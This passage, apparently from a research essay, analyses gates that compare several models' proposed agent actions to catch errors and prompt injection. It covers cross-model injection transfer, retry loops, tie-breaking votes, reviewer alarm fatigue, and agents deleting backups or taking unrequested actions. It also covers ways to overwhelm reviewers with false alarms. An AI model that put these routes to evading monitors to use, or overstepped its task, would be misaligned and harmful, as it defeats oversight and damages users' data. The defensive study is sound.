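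The proof assumes the limit f, so the designer needs some other reason to believe that only one member will be compromised. There may be a good reason when the members are separate servers, because an attacker has to break into each one. But a planted text reaches all the models at once and can compromise every model that is susceptible to it. deVadoss and Artzt recommend using different models to avoid common failures, yet their design gives every module the same input.

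Suppose a group consists of Opus and three of the other models in the competition, and an attacker uses a text that has worked on Opus. If the text works on Opus again, and on each of the others at the transfer rates above, it will compromise between 2.3 and 3.4 of the four models on average, which exceeds the limit of one. Once three models follow the text, the system approves the attacker's action with the full majority that the theory requires. A gate that requires all four proposals to match would still hold the action, unless the fourth model also complied.

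Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents could still reach the right answer with six faulty members, far beyond the classical limit. But the faulty agents were mostly weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo in a group with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose ten questions per task that strong models tended to get right and weak ones wrong, so a reliable member was available to persuade the others. If an injection fools the strongest model too, the group has no reliable member to correct it.

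### Variants that cannot all fail to the same attack

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a computer security method of building two or more variants of one program so that a given kind of attack cannot succeed on all of them. The method therefore doesn't depend on versions happening to differ. John Knight, one of the researchers, had shown twenty years earlier that independently written programs fail together.

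Their simplest example protects a web server against attacks that make a program read or write at a memory address chosen by the attacker:

1. A tool builds two variants of the server. One uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0, and the other only addresses that begin with a 1.
2. The system copies every incoming request to both variants.
3. Each variant runs until it makes a *system call*, which is a request to the operating system, for instance to read a file or send data. The monitor makes it wait there for the other variant.
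4. If both variants make the same call with equivalent arguments, the monitor carries it out once and gives both of them the result.
5. If the calls differ, or one variant has crashed, the monitor stops both before the call takes effect.

Any address the attacker chooses begins with either 0 or 1, so it is invalid in one of the variants, and that variant crashes. Knowing exactly how the variants work doesn't help the attacker, so the method needs no secrets.

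Cox and colleagues prove that this kind of protection follows from two properties. *Normal equivalence* means that the variants stay in matching states as long as the input is harmless. *Detection* means that any input of the chosen kind that compromises one variant makes another raise an alarm. A gate needs something like both, the first to avoid false alarms and the second to catch attacks.

The guarantee covers only the kind of attack that the designers planned for. Splitting the addresses does not stop an attack that uses relative positions in memory. A second pair of variants, with different tags on their instructions, blocks code that an attacker inserts but not an attack that misuses the program's existing code. *dMVX* (2020) makes the same point about later systems, whose guarantees depend on which differences the administrator builds in.

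Those later systems are called *multi-variant execution*. *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* (Volckaert, De Sutter and colleagues, 2016) lists three requirements: a monitor that the variants cannot tamper with, system calls that proceed in lockstep, and variants that differ in the right way. It also addresses false alarms, which can occur when a program does several things at once. Two variants may do them in a different order and so make different calls, even though nobody is attacking. The solution is to record the order in one variant and force the others to repeat it.

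Two laboratories' models differ in many ways, but nobody designed those differences to make an instruction work on one model and fail on the other. Cox and colleagues discussed a similar unplanned difference, between variants running on two types of processor. They thought most malicious code for one processor would probably crash the other, but they couldn't rule out code that runs on both, and they mention a prize-winning program from 1984 that ran on two machines of the time. *DMON* (Voulimeneas and Parzefall, 2019) later combined two processor types anyway, to make the variants differ more. Writing one English sentence that works on two language models is easier than writing one piece of machine code that works on two processors.

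### Differences that could work for agents

The nearest equivalent of the instruction tags would be a mark on every trusted instruction, so that a model could ignore unmarked ones. A processor can enforce such a rule absolutely, but a model only learns to follow it most of the time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that training models to give marked instructions more weight reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) instead describes a defense that varies the structure of the prompt so that attackers can't predict it. This defense again depends on a secret, and text that is merely persuasive may work in any structure.

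*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same model twice on the same retrieved text, once with the user's request and once with a neutral task in its place. Without the engineer's request, only something in the files would prompt the model to delete backups in the second run. The system therefore treats agreement as the warning sign and raises an alarm if both runs propose similar tool calls.

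This method, combined with an extra defensive prompt, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32% in a standard test, while the agent still completed about 69% of its tasks. Figures this low need careful checking, because test software can fail unnoticed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes test software that, because of a defect, removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent saw them but still counted each one as an attack. The method should have trouble when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file, since both runs may then propose the same legitimate action.

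An injection works only if the model reads it. The most direct way to make the two models differ is therefore to show the checking model the user's request but not the untrusted text. Google does this in Chrome, as Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. One model reads web pages and plans the agent's actions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and checks whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

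Google built both models from Gemini. That would be a serious weakness in an ordinary disagreement gate, but it matters less here because the protection comes from limiting what the second model can read. Planted text could still reach that model through the description if it included a file name or message written by the attacker. Passing on only items such as dates, sizes and the type of action would be safer.

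*SIEVE* (2025) applies the same idea before the agent starts. The software uses the request and the list of available tools to predict the agent's steps, and later checks what the agent proposes against this prediction. It uses a language model only when this check is not enough, which can happen because the right action may change as the agent learns more.

### What the checking model no longer knows

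Withholding the text nearly guarantees detection of actions unrelated to the request, such as emailing a customer list during a backup clean-up. But it gives up normal equivalence, because two models with different information will often propose different actions when nothing is wrong.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, tested how well predictions of an agent's tools could serve as a reference for checking its actions. With no attack under way, predictions made one step at a time, from everything the agent had read so far, scored 59–72%. Plans made before the agent had read anything scored only 10–16%. Withholding the text accounts for only part of this gap, because predicting a whole task is also harder than predicting the next step. A gate that compared one step at a time but still withheld the text would presumably score somewhere in between.

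Outside text can also contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. Using test tasks that include such cases, Wang and colleagues found that restricting the agent's tools in advance may block steps it needs later. Their own system removes only the passages that another model judges malicious, then has the agent propose its action again. This keeps more of the useful information, but that model has to read the planted text, so the attacker could fool it too.

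In the backup example, a checking model that can't read the folder's contents is safe from the planted file. But it also can't read the genuine note explaining that the nightly copies depend on January's, because the gate treats both as text files in the same folder. The checking model then has only the engineer's request to delete old backups and the agent's proposal to delete the oldest one. The proposal appears to match the request, so the model may well approve it. The attacks in the second Gray Swan competition were similar by design, since every harmful action was related to the task the agent was already doing.

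The company can recover some of this information by moving the note into the agents' standing instructions, which outsiders can't edit. Both models can then read it safely. This works for facts the company knows in advance, but not for those the agent discovers while working.

A company could also use two checking models, one from another laboratory that sees the full context and one that never sees untrusted text. The first would look for ordinary mistakes and the second for injections. Cox and colleagues suggested a similar combination for web servers, with two engineered variants and a third server from a different developer. If an objection from either model were enough to hold an action, the company would have to deal with false alarms from both. It could reduce these by using the isolated model only after the agent has read something that an outsider could have written. To do that,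 it would need software that tracks where each piece of text came from, as in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), where only the user's request counts as a trusted statement of what the user wants.

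## Setting the trigger and handling the alarms

A gate that stops more bad actions usually stops more good ones too. In the worked example, the acting model gets 50 of 1,000 actions wrong, and the gate catches 35.2 of them and misses 14.8. It also holds 75.4 good actions because only the checking model was wrong. Both models are right on the other 874.6 actions, but if the comparator reports a mismatch on 10% of those pairs, the gate holds 87.5 more. (Exact matching of tool calls would raise many more of these alarms, and normalised matching somewhat fewer.) A reviewer would then have about 198 alarms to check, of which 18% are for bad actions.

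### Rules for two and three models

A company that is not satisfied with these numbers can add a second checking model. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and its errors overlap with the acting model's to the same extent. Under a unanimity rule, an action runs only if all three proposals match. Under a two-of-three rule, it runs if at least one checking model matches the acting model's proposal.

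The unanimity rule misses only the errors that both checking models share with the acting model, while the two-of-three rule misses any error that either of them shares. The missed errors under the two rules therefore always add up to 29.6, twice the figure for one checking model. False alarms add up to 325.8, also twice the figure for one model. How each total divides between the rules depends on how often both checking models are wrong about the same action, which can't be worked out from correlations between pairs. The table is based on the assumption that the second checking model would miss two-thirds of the errors the first one misses and object to a third of the sound actions the first one objects to.

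| Rule, per 1,000 actions | Missed | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checking model, hold on any mismatch | 14.8 | 35.2 | 162.9 | 18% |
| Two checking models, hold unless both match | 9.9 | 40.1 | 271.5 | 13% |
| Two checking models, hold unless one matches | 19.7 | 30.3 | 54.3 | 36% |

Under this two-of-three rule, only the acting model's action can run. An ordinary majority vote would also let the two checking models overrule it with an action of their own, which is much riskier.

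### Holding only what nobody can undo

The rule can also depend on how much harm an action could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, because version control keeps the old versions. Shell commands and changes outside the folder are checked.

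Gating only irreversible actions would greatly reduce the workload. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared to be irreversible. With that share gated, 1,000 actions would raise 1.6 alarms instead of 198 at the rates in the worked example. A wider filter could gate every action that needs to go outside the agent's restricted environment. These made up 7.2% of actions in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), so gating them would raise about 14 alarms per 1,000 actions.

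These estimates assume that irreversible actions go wrong as often as other actions, which nobody has shown. The gate would also have to recognise irreversible actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by consequence, such as deleting or spending, from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category got through.

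Even a correct label describes the tool rather than the particular call. Deleting a nightly copy that exists elsewhere does no lasting harm, but the same tool can delete the January copy. Gating every deletion would be safer than relying on a model to pick out the dangerous ones, since that model could repeat the acting model's mistake.

### Weighing a hold against its cost

Holding an action makes sense when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of review and delay:

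q × r × H > C

Here q is the chance that the held action is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer notices, H is the harm the action would do, and C is the cost of one review, including the delay. In the example, q is 0.18. If a review costs $10 and the reviewer always notices, the gate should hold any action that could do more than about $56 of harm. If the reviewer notices only one bad action in seven, the threshold rises to about $390.

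*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a perfect reviewer: an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. Held actions in the example are right 82% of the time, so reviewing them is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 5.6 times as much as a review.

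*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a helper that takes over the task and may also get it wrong. Handing over then makes sense only if the helper's chance of being right exceeds the agent's by more than the handover cost divided by the error cost. A helper that is right on less than 82% of the held actions would therefore make matters worse even if handovers cost nothing. That accuracy is hard to reach because alarms tend to come from the harder requests.

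The cost rule also helps choose between the rules in the table. Unanimity requires 227 more reviews than two-of-three and stops 9.9 more bad actions, so with a perfect reviewer it is the better choice only if stopping a bad action is worth more than about 23 reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counts a missed action as equal to 5 false alarms if it only needed approval and to 50 if it should have been blocked. With those weights, two-of-three would suit actions that only need approval, and unanimity would suit actions that should be blocked.

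### When stopping is safe

Airbus aircraft have used a kind of disagreement gate for decades. *Airbus fcs* (Sommerville, 2004) describes flight control computers in which a command unit and a monitor unit run different software on separate hardware, and a comparator checks their results. Bishop writes that the pair shuts down if the results differ by more than a set amount, and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) says that the system must not send wrong signals and must stay available. Shutting down a pair that disagrees helps prevent wrong signals, while having other pairs ready helps keep the system available.

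On a railway, stopping is safe. An interlocking controls the signals and points, and Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer note that in the worst case a wrong output can cause a collision. The patent *Railway control signal dynamic output interlocking systems* describes a design in which the computer must send a constantly alternating signal to keep equipment in a potentially unsafe setting. If the computer freezes, its signal stops alternating, so the equipment goes to its safe setting and the trains wait.

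Bishop describes how Canadian CANDU reactors use two different computer systems, each triggering its own shutdown mechanism. Either can stop the reactor alone, so no comparator is needed. In a reactor protection system, small disagreements near the limit do little harm because conditions soon change and the next readings resolve them. Waiting won't reliably resolve a disagreement over an agent's action, because an instruction such as "delete the old backups" stays just as vague.

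Engineers worked out the safe state of these systems in advance. An agent usually has a safe state at the start of a task, because if the gate holds the first deletion, all the files are still there. A few steps later, it may not have one. Suppose the agent switches off the nightly backup job to tidy the folder, and the gate allows this because both models agree. The gate then holds the next step, a deletion, on Friday evening. The company makes no backups until someone reviews the alarm on Monday.

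In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in tests. Seven of 17 models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for booking a new one contradicted each other. A gate that compared single steps might have allowed the cancellation, because so many models chose it, and then held the new booking, leaving the customer with neither flight.

It is therefore better to compare plans before the first step that would do harm if the later steps never ran. The agent can also make the sequence safer by reserving the new flight before it cancels the old one. Where that isn't possible, someone has to decide in advance what the harness should do during a hold, such as turning the backup job back on.

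### People as reviewers

One way to handle an alarm is to ask a person, but users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. The figure given earlier was 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check, so engineers guarding their own database may well do better.

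Yan's participants did better, although none of them worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Plain-language prompts described each action. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged. All 7 unrequested actions were among them, so 70% of the alarms were real, yet this group blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. In both groups, more than a third of participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet without being asked to.

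Reducing false alarms didn't make people more careful in Yan's study, but each person spent only about two minutes making decisions, too little time for fatigue to matter much. Hospital staff are exposed to alarms for much longer. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any intervention, about the same share as in the worked example. Staff come to assume that an alarm is probably harmless, and they respond late to real emergencies. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the problem to designers who set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything.

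Turan simulated how such fatigue would affect a gate. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of alarms exceeds its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further alarm, down to a minimum of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, escalating every action let more dangerous ones through than escalating 64–72% of the actions. With a capacity of 50 alarms, for example, 39% of dangerous actions got through under full escalation and 22% at the best setting. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real reviewers.

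Applying the same curve to the worked example changes which rule is best. If one reviewer with a capacity of 50 handles all the alarms from 1,000 actions in one stretch, with the real ones spread evenly among them, the final results are:

| Rule | Alarms | Bad actions the gate holds | Bad actions the reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checking model, hold on any mismatch | 198 | 35.2 | 17 |
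| Two checking models, hold unless both match | 312 | 40.1 | 15 |
| Two checking models, hold unless one matches | 85 | 30.3 | 26 |

The rule that holds the fewest bad actions for review ends up stopping the most of them. A company with several reviewers, or with alarms spread over a month, would have less of this problem. An attacker could make it worse by planting confusing material that sets off many false alarms before the real one. In Turan's simulation of such an attack, a gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones.

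What the reviewer sees also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned prompts off or otherwise approved actions automatically. Even people who make an effort can check the wrong things. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not they had caught the problem.

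A disagreement gate has an advantage over an ordinary permission prompt because it can show where the two proposals differ. An engineer who reads "One model would delete the January copy and the other would keep it" knows which file to check. None of these studies tested whether such a message improves reviews.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the gate learned from tired reviewers' approvals which mismatches to ignore, it would gradually stop raising alarms that someone should have read.

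### Third models, questions and retries

A third model can break ties so that people see fewer alarms. If it is only allowed to release the acting model's proposal, this is the two-of-three rule described above. This rule removes about 109 of the 163 false alarms but also releases 4.9 bad actions that the gate had caught.

The tie-breaker lets more wrong actions through if it can also approve the checking model's proposal. Suppose the errors of the two checking models also have a correlation of 0.3. Both are then wrong on 37 of 1,000 actions, and they choose the same wrong action on about 22 of those. In 12 of these 22, the acting model proposes something else, often the right action, and the other two outvote it. The system carries out about 32 wrong actions per 1,000, more than twice the 14.8 that the simple gate misses.

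This brings back the weakness of masking, because the vote discards the warning whenever two models share an error. The error then looks more trustworthy because it won the vote.

Anthropic's automated check shows a similar trade-off in real use, although one model does both stages. A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones that staff had collected from real sessions. A second stage reconsidered only the flagged actions, with more careful reasoning, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A third model could make the same mistake about "delete the old backups", since the engineer did ask for a deletion.

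Letting a third model break the tie is therefore reasonable for low-stakes, reversible actions. For a deletion or a payment, the third model would be more useful for explaining the disagreement to the person who decides.

When a vague request causes the mismatch, the best response is to ask the user what they meant. The engineer's answer to "Do you still need the January copy?" gives both models information that neither had, and they can use it for the rest of the task. A question is also harder to dismiss than a prompt with an "approve" button. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention when an agent presents a real choice.

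The easiest response to a block is to let the acting model try again. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, a second model reviewed 720 of 10,000 actions and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. The code editor Cursor also gives the agent the reason for a block, and the agent can then narrow the action or choose another tool.

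Both systems use the review design, where a reviewer judges each new attempt. Retrying is more dangerous with separate proposals, because the models may eventually match by chance. Suppose the acting model would delete the January copy in 50% of its runs and the checking model in 40%, and each keeps it otherwise. In a single round, they both propose the deletion 20% of the time and both keep the file 30% of the time, and the gate holds the action the other 50% of the time. If the gate keeps retrying until the proposals match, the deletion goes through 40% of the time, twice as often as in a single round.

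If the acting model sees the other model's proposal before it retries, the two are more likely to match, but the match is weak evidence because the acting model may have deferred. The number of retries should at least be limited. Anthropic's system escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

A simpler alternative is to drop the checking model and rely on the agent to stop when it is unsure. This adds almost no overhead and already happens. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The data doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

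*AgentAbstain* tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or contradictory evidence. On average, the 17 models responded correctly to 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should refuse or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Stronger models have come out since, but among those tested, the models that were better at carrying out tasks were not better at recognizing when to stop.

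Two findings from Liu and colleagues are especially relevant to irreversible actions. The models were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. When the problem became visible only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already received the relevant fact from a tool. A checking model that read the same result might or might not notice what the acting model overlooked.

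Models also differ widely in how sure they need to be before they act without escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for two others, so those two would escalate most decisions even at near-perfect accuracy. When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases tested.

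Telling the models how serious an error would be helped mainly when they also reasoned at length. When GPT-5-mini did so with that information, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model, fine-tuned to calculate the expected loss, decided almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was, but only about 84% of its decisions were correct when the prompt left that figure out.

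Ordinary software can easily do the calculation, but an agent lacks a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. Comparing its proposals with a second model's can supply one. In the worked example, the acting model is right on 95% of actions overall, but on 98% when the proposals match and 82% when they don't. A company could measure these rates on its own past actions and apply the cost rule without relying on either model's stated confidence.

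Self-escalation fails when the agent is confidently wrong, which Shaikh identifies as the method's main limit. An agent that is certain the January copy is redundant is unlikely to ask about it, but a checking model may still propose keeping it. However, an agent that detects a gap in the request can ask before it proposes anything, even if the checking model would have made the same bad guess. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, and to send the agent's questions straight to the user without counting them as mismatches.

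## Tests on agents that act

The simplest alternative to using another laboratory's model as a checker is to run the acting model a second time. A test of a disagreement gate therefore has to account for how much an agent's actions vary between runs.

### One agent, repeated

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave 200 questions to agents built on four models and ran each agent ten times per question. Each question required facts from several short texts, and the agents could search for a title, retrieve a text or give a final answer. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B followed 4.2.

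The agents were right less often when their runs varied more. They answered 82–87% of questions correctly when their runs followed at most two sequences, and 41–65% when they followed four or more. Part of the reason is that hard questions cause both variation and errors. Once Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link disappeared for Claude but remained for the other three models. The best measure of variation for each model detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. The agents' stated confidence did about as well as guessing (0.48 to 0.55). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number.

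Mehta then accepted an answer only if three runs of the same model gave it. In effect, this rule blocked all other answers, and the published rates imply how many of those were wrong and how many were right.

| Model | Right in a single run | Three runs agreed | Right when they agreed | Wrong answers held | Right answers held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 59% | 33% |
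| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 68% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 74% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 38% | 34% |

For three of the models, two extra runs held 59–74% of wrong answers and at least a third of right ones. The two-laboratory gate in the worked example held about as many wrong answers but only 17% of right ones. For Gemini, the check was barely better than holding a third of all answers at random. If another laboratory's model caught 70% of wrong answers, that alone would therefore not show that the other laboratory had contributed anything.

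These agents only looked things up, and the check compared their final answers. Agreement on the agents' second action alone was almost useless for predicting failure, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. That is discouraging for a gate that compares single steps, but it may not apply to actions that change things, because two different deletions are less likely to both be right than two different searches, which can easily lead to the same text. Mehta also ran the agents on 50 coding tasks, in which they do change files. The models ranked in the same order for consistency, but success rates are available for only ten of those tasks, so the coding runs don't show whether variation predicted failure.

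Self-agreement also depends on how much randomness the operator allows. On 20 questions, removing randomness reduced the average number of different sequences Claude produced in five runs from 1.7 to 1.0, while its accuracy stayed at 85%. At that setting, checking for disagreement with a second run would have caught almost none of its errors.

Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, compared a small model's repeated proposals for each step of a task. The model had to find an object in a simulated house and put it in the right place, choosing each action from a list. Its proposals agreed more often in tasks that it went on to complete. But voting among four or eight proposals at every step gave a success rate of 36.7%, the same as with one proposal. The model was probably too weak to complete the other tasks however often it tried.

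### Agreement without success

Agents can also agree because everything they try fails. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) saved 12 states in which an agent had failed partway through a task. From each state, three GPT-5.6 models made eight attempts at each of three responses: retrying, checking the work so far, and handing over to a new agent. The researchers then looked at whether the same response did best in separate batches of attempts.

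For one model, with one attempt per response in each batch, two batches agreed on the best response 85.4% of the time. Yet the responses chosen this way succeeded in only 1.4% of later attempts. Every match came from a pair of batches in which all three responses had failed and therefore tied for best. The researchers also prove that a record of winners can't distinguish a pair of responses that work 90% and 80% of the time from a pair that work 20% and 10% of the time.

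The success rate was this low partly because the models broke the test's protocol in 487 of the 864 attempts. The study also measured agreement about which response had worked, whereas a gate compares the next actions that two models propose. But a test of a gate could go wrong in a similar way if it counted two malformed commands as a match. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), which compares agents' first actions from the same starting state, never counts two invalid actions as agreement.

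The best evidence on whether different models choose wrongly in the same situations comes from *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which tested 18 systems on the same 19,663 saved states, mostly from simulated households, text games and customer service. Each system picked the next action from a list. Seventeen were fast systems that score the options without writing out any reasoning, and the other was a reasoning model, GPT-6.1. The systems also answered factual questions about each state, which showed whether they had understood it.

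Fourteen of the fast systems chose the correct action more than half the time. On 141 states, all fourteen answered every factual question correctly but still chose a wrong action. None would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on 40% of these states and 88% overall. As the checking model, it would have blocked at least 40% of the fast systems' errors on these states, and perhaps more, because it would also have blocked an error when it chose a different wrong action.

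At least eleven of the fourteen systems derive from two families of open models, Qwen and Gemma, so this is weaker evidence about models from separate laboratories than it would be if all fourteen had been built independently. The answer key was also too strict. In the simulators where Li and colleagues could check, 5–42% of the choices marked wrong for a system were as good as the ones the key listed.

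In the customer-service states where the right step was a tool call, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases. Four of the fast systems did so in only 2.8–7.0%. These results suggest that a checking model could raise false alarms, since using GPT-6.1 in that role would have held many of those confirmed changes for review.

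### Semantic Quorum Assurance

Semantic Quorum Assurance, a prototype built by He and Yu, blocks changes to cloud systems. Its models only review proposals. Each model receives the proposed change in a structured form, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what the agent saw, which tools it ran and what reasons it gave.

Finally, the control software gives each reviewer current system data suited to its role, such as security auditor or database administrator. This partly solves the problem of an agent's own searches determining what a checking model reads, but the agent's reasons could still sway the reviewers.

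The number of reviewers depends on a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 − (1 − base)(1 − ηU)

base = the largest of B × P, γI and λD

B is the share of the system that the change affects, P the level of privilege it needs, I how hard it is to undo, D how sensitive the data are, and U how incomplete or out of date the evidence is. The company sets the weights η, γ and λ, each between 0 and 1. Because the base is the largest value, one serious danger is enough to make it high. Deleting the January copy affects a single file, but nobody can undo it, so I is 1. If γ is 0.9 and nothing else scores higher, the base is 0.9. With U at 0.5 and η at 0.4, the risk is 0.92.

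In the tests, two reviewers judged each low-risk change, four each medium-risk change and seven each high-risk change. An approval counts for more if the reviewer has authority in the field and a high confidence score, which the software adjusts using past results. The approvals' total weight has to reach a threshold that rises with the risk. A single confident rejection from a reviewer in certain roles blocks the change.

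He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, of which 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to tune the system and excluded the 30 ambiguous scenarios among the other 400. They ran each of the remaining 370 five times.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
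| Panel of one compact model, repeated | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full panel without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full panel with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The single reviewer that produced the 18.5% was therefore the proposing model checking its own proposals, and the full panel did better on both measures. If 50 of 1,000 proposed changes were unsafe, the panel would raise about 79 alarms at its measured rates, and 63% of them would be real, compared with 18% in the worked example.

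It is much less clear that using models from different laboratories caused the improvement. The reviewers in He and Yu's study came from four models, including two leading ones from different providers, but the paper withholds all the names. The same-model panel used only the compact model, so it was probably weaker as well as less diverse. The most telling result is in the last row, where the panel kept its mix of models but had generic instructions instead of specialist roles. It approved 14.8% of unsafe changes, not far below the self-review.

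The specialist instructions also matched the test's unsafe scenarios unusually well. For example, the scenarios included deleting the only usable backup, and one of the specialist roles was a backup and recovery reviewer. In practice, a company can't always know in advance which specialist it will need.

The 0.3% corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, and those trials repeat 120 scenarios built from a limited set of templates. The headline figures exclude the ambiguous scenarios, which are the ones most like "delete the old backups". In one, an agent wants to change a database password, but the evidence doesn't show whether the programs that use it are ready for the new one. The right response is to reject the change or ask for more information, and the headline figures don't show how often the panel did so.

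Reviews added little time or expense. A review took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, and cost between half a cent and eight cents.

### Companies that combine several suppliers' models

The AI company Lyzr makes a much bigger claim for a system that puts models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google side by side. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe how it works:

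1. The system divides a job into small tasks and has small models attempt each task five times.
2. It turns the outputs into vectors and groups those that are similar enough.
3. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the outputs, a language model picks the best output from it.
4. Otherwise the system collects more outputs, up to thirteen, and then picks from the largest group regardless.

Disagreement therefore leads to more attempts but never stops the task. Lyzr reports that this approach cut errors from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million on work such as matching invoices and routing customer requests.

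The figure of 3.4 errors per million actions is hard to believe, and is better read as a projection than as a measurement. The reported error rate for five attempts, 0.11%, is almost exactly what a formula for independent errors predicts. But Lyzr puts the correlation between different suppliers' models at about 0.08, and its own formula for correlated errors gives roughly 4,000 errors per million actions at that level, even with thirteen attempts. Under the stated rule, three matching outputs out of five settle a task, so the extra attempts can't correct a mistake that three models share. It would take about 1.35 million graded actions without an error to be 99% confident of a rate below 3.4 per million, and the description of the test set-up doesn't give the number of actions.

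*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* describes a research system that is closer to a gate, and makes weaker claims about it. GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 vote, and a scientist breaks ties after reading each model's short reason. The scientist had to step in on only a small fraction of decisions, which shows that the models usually agreed but not whether they were right when they did. A majority can also keep or discard a code change over one model's objection, whereas a strict gate would stop the action.

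There appears to be no published test of a full disagreement gate, in which models from different laboratories propose actions separately and a mismatch blocks the action. One may exist under another name or inside a company. *LEAP*, Xu and colleagues' system for speeding up agents, has most of the necessary parts. It runs a small model's proposed actions in a copy of the environment and keeps them only if a larger model independently chooses the same ones. But after a mismatch, it carries out the larger model's action.

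### The missing experiment

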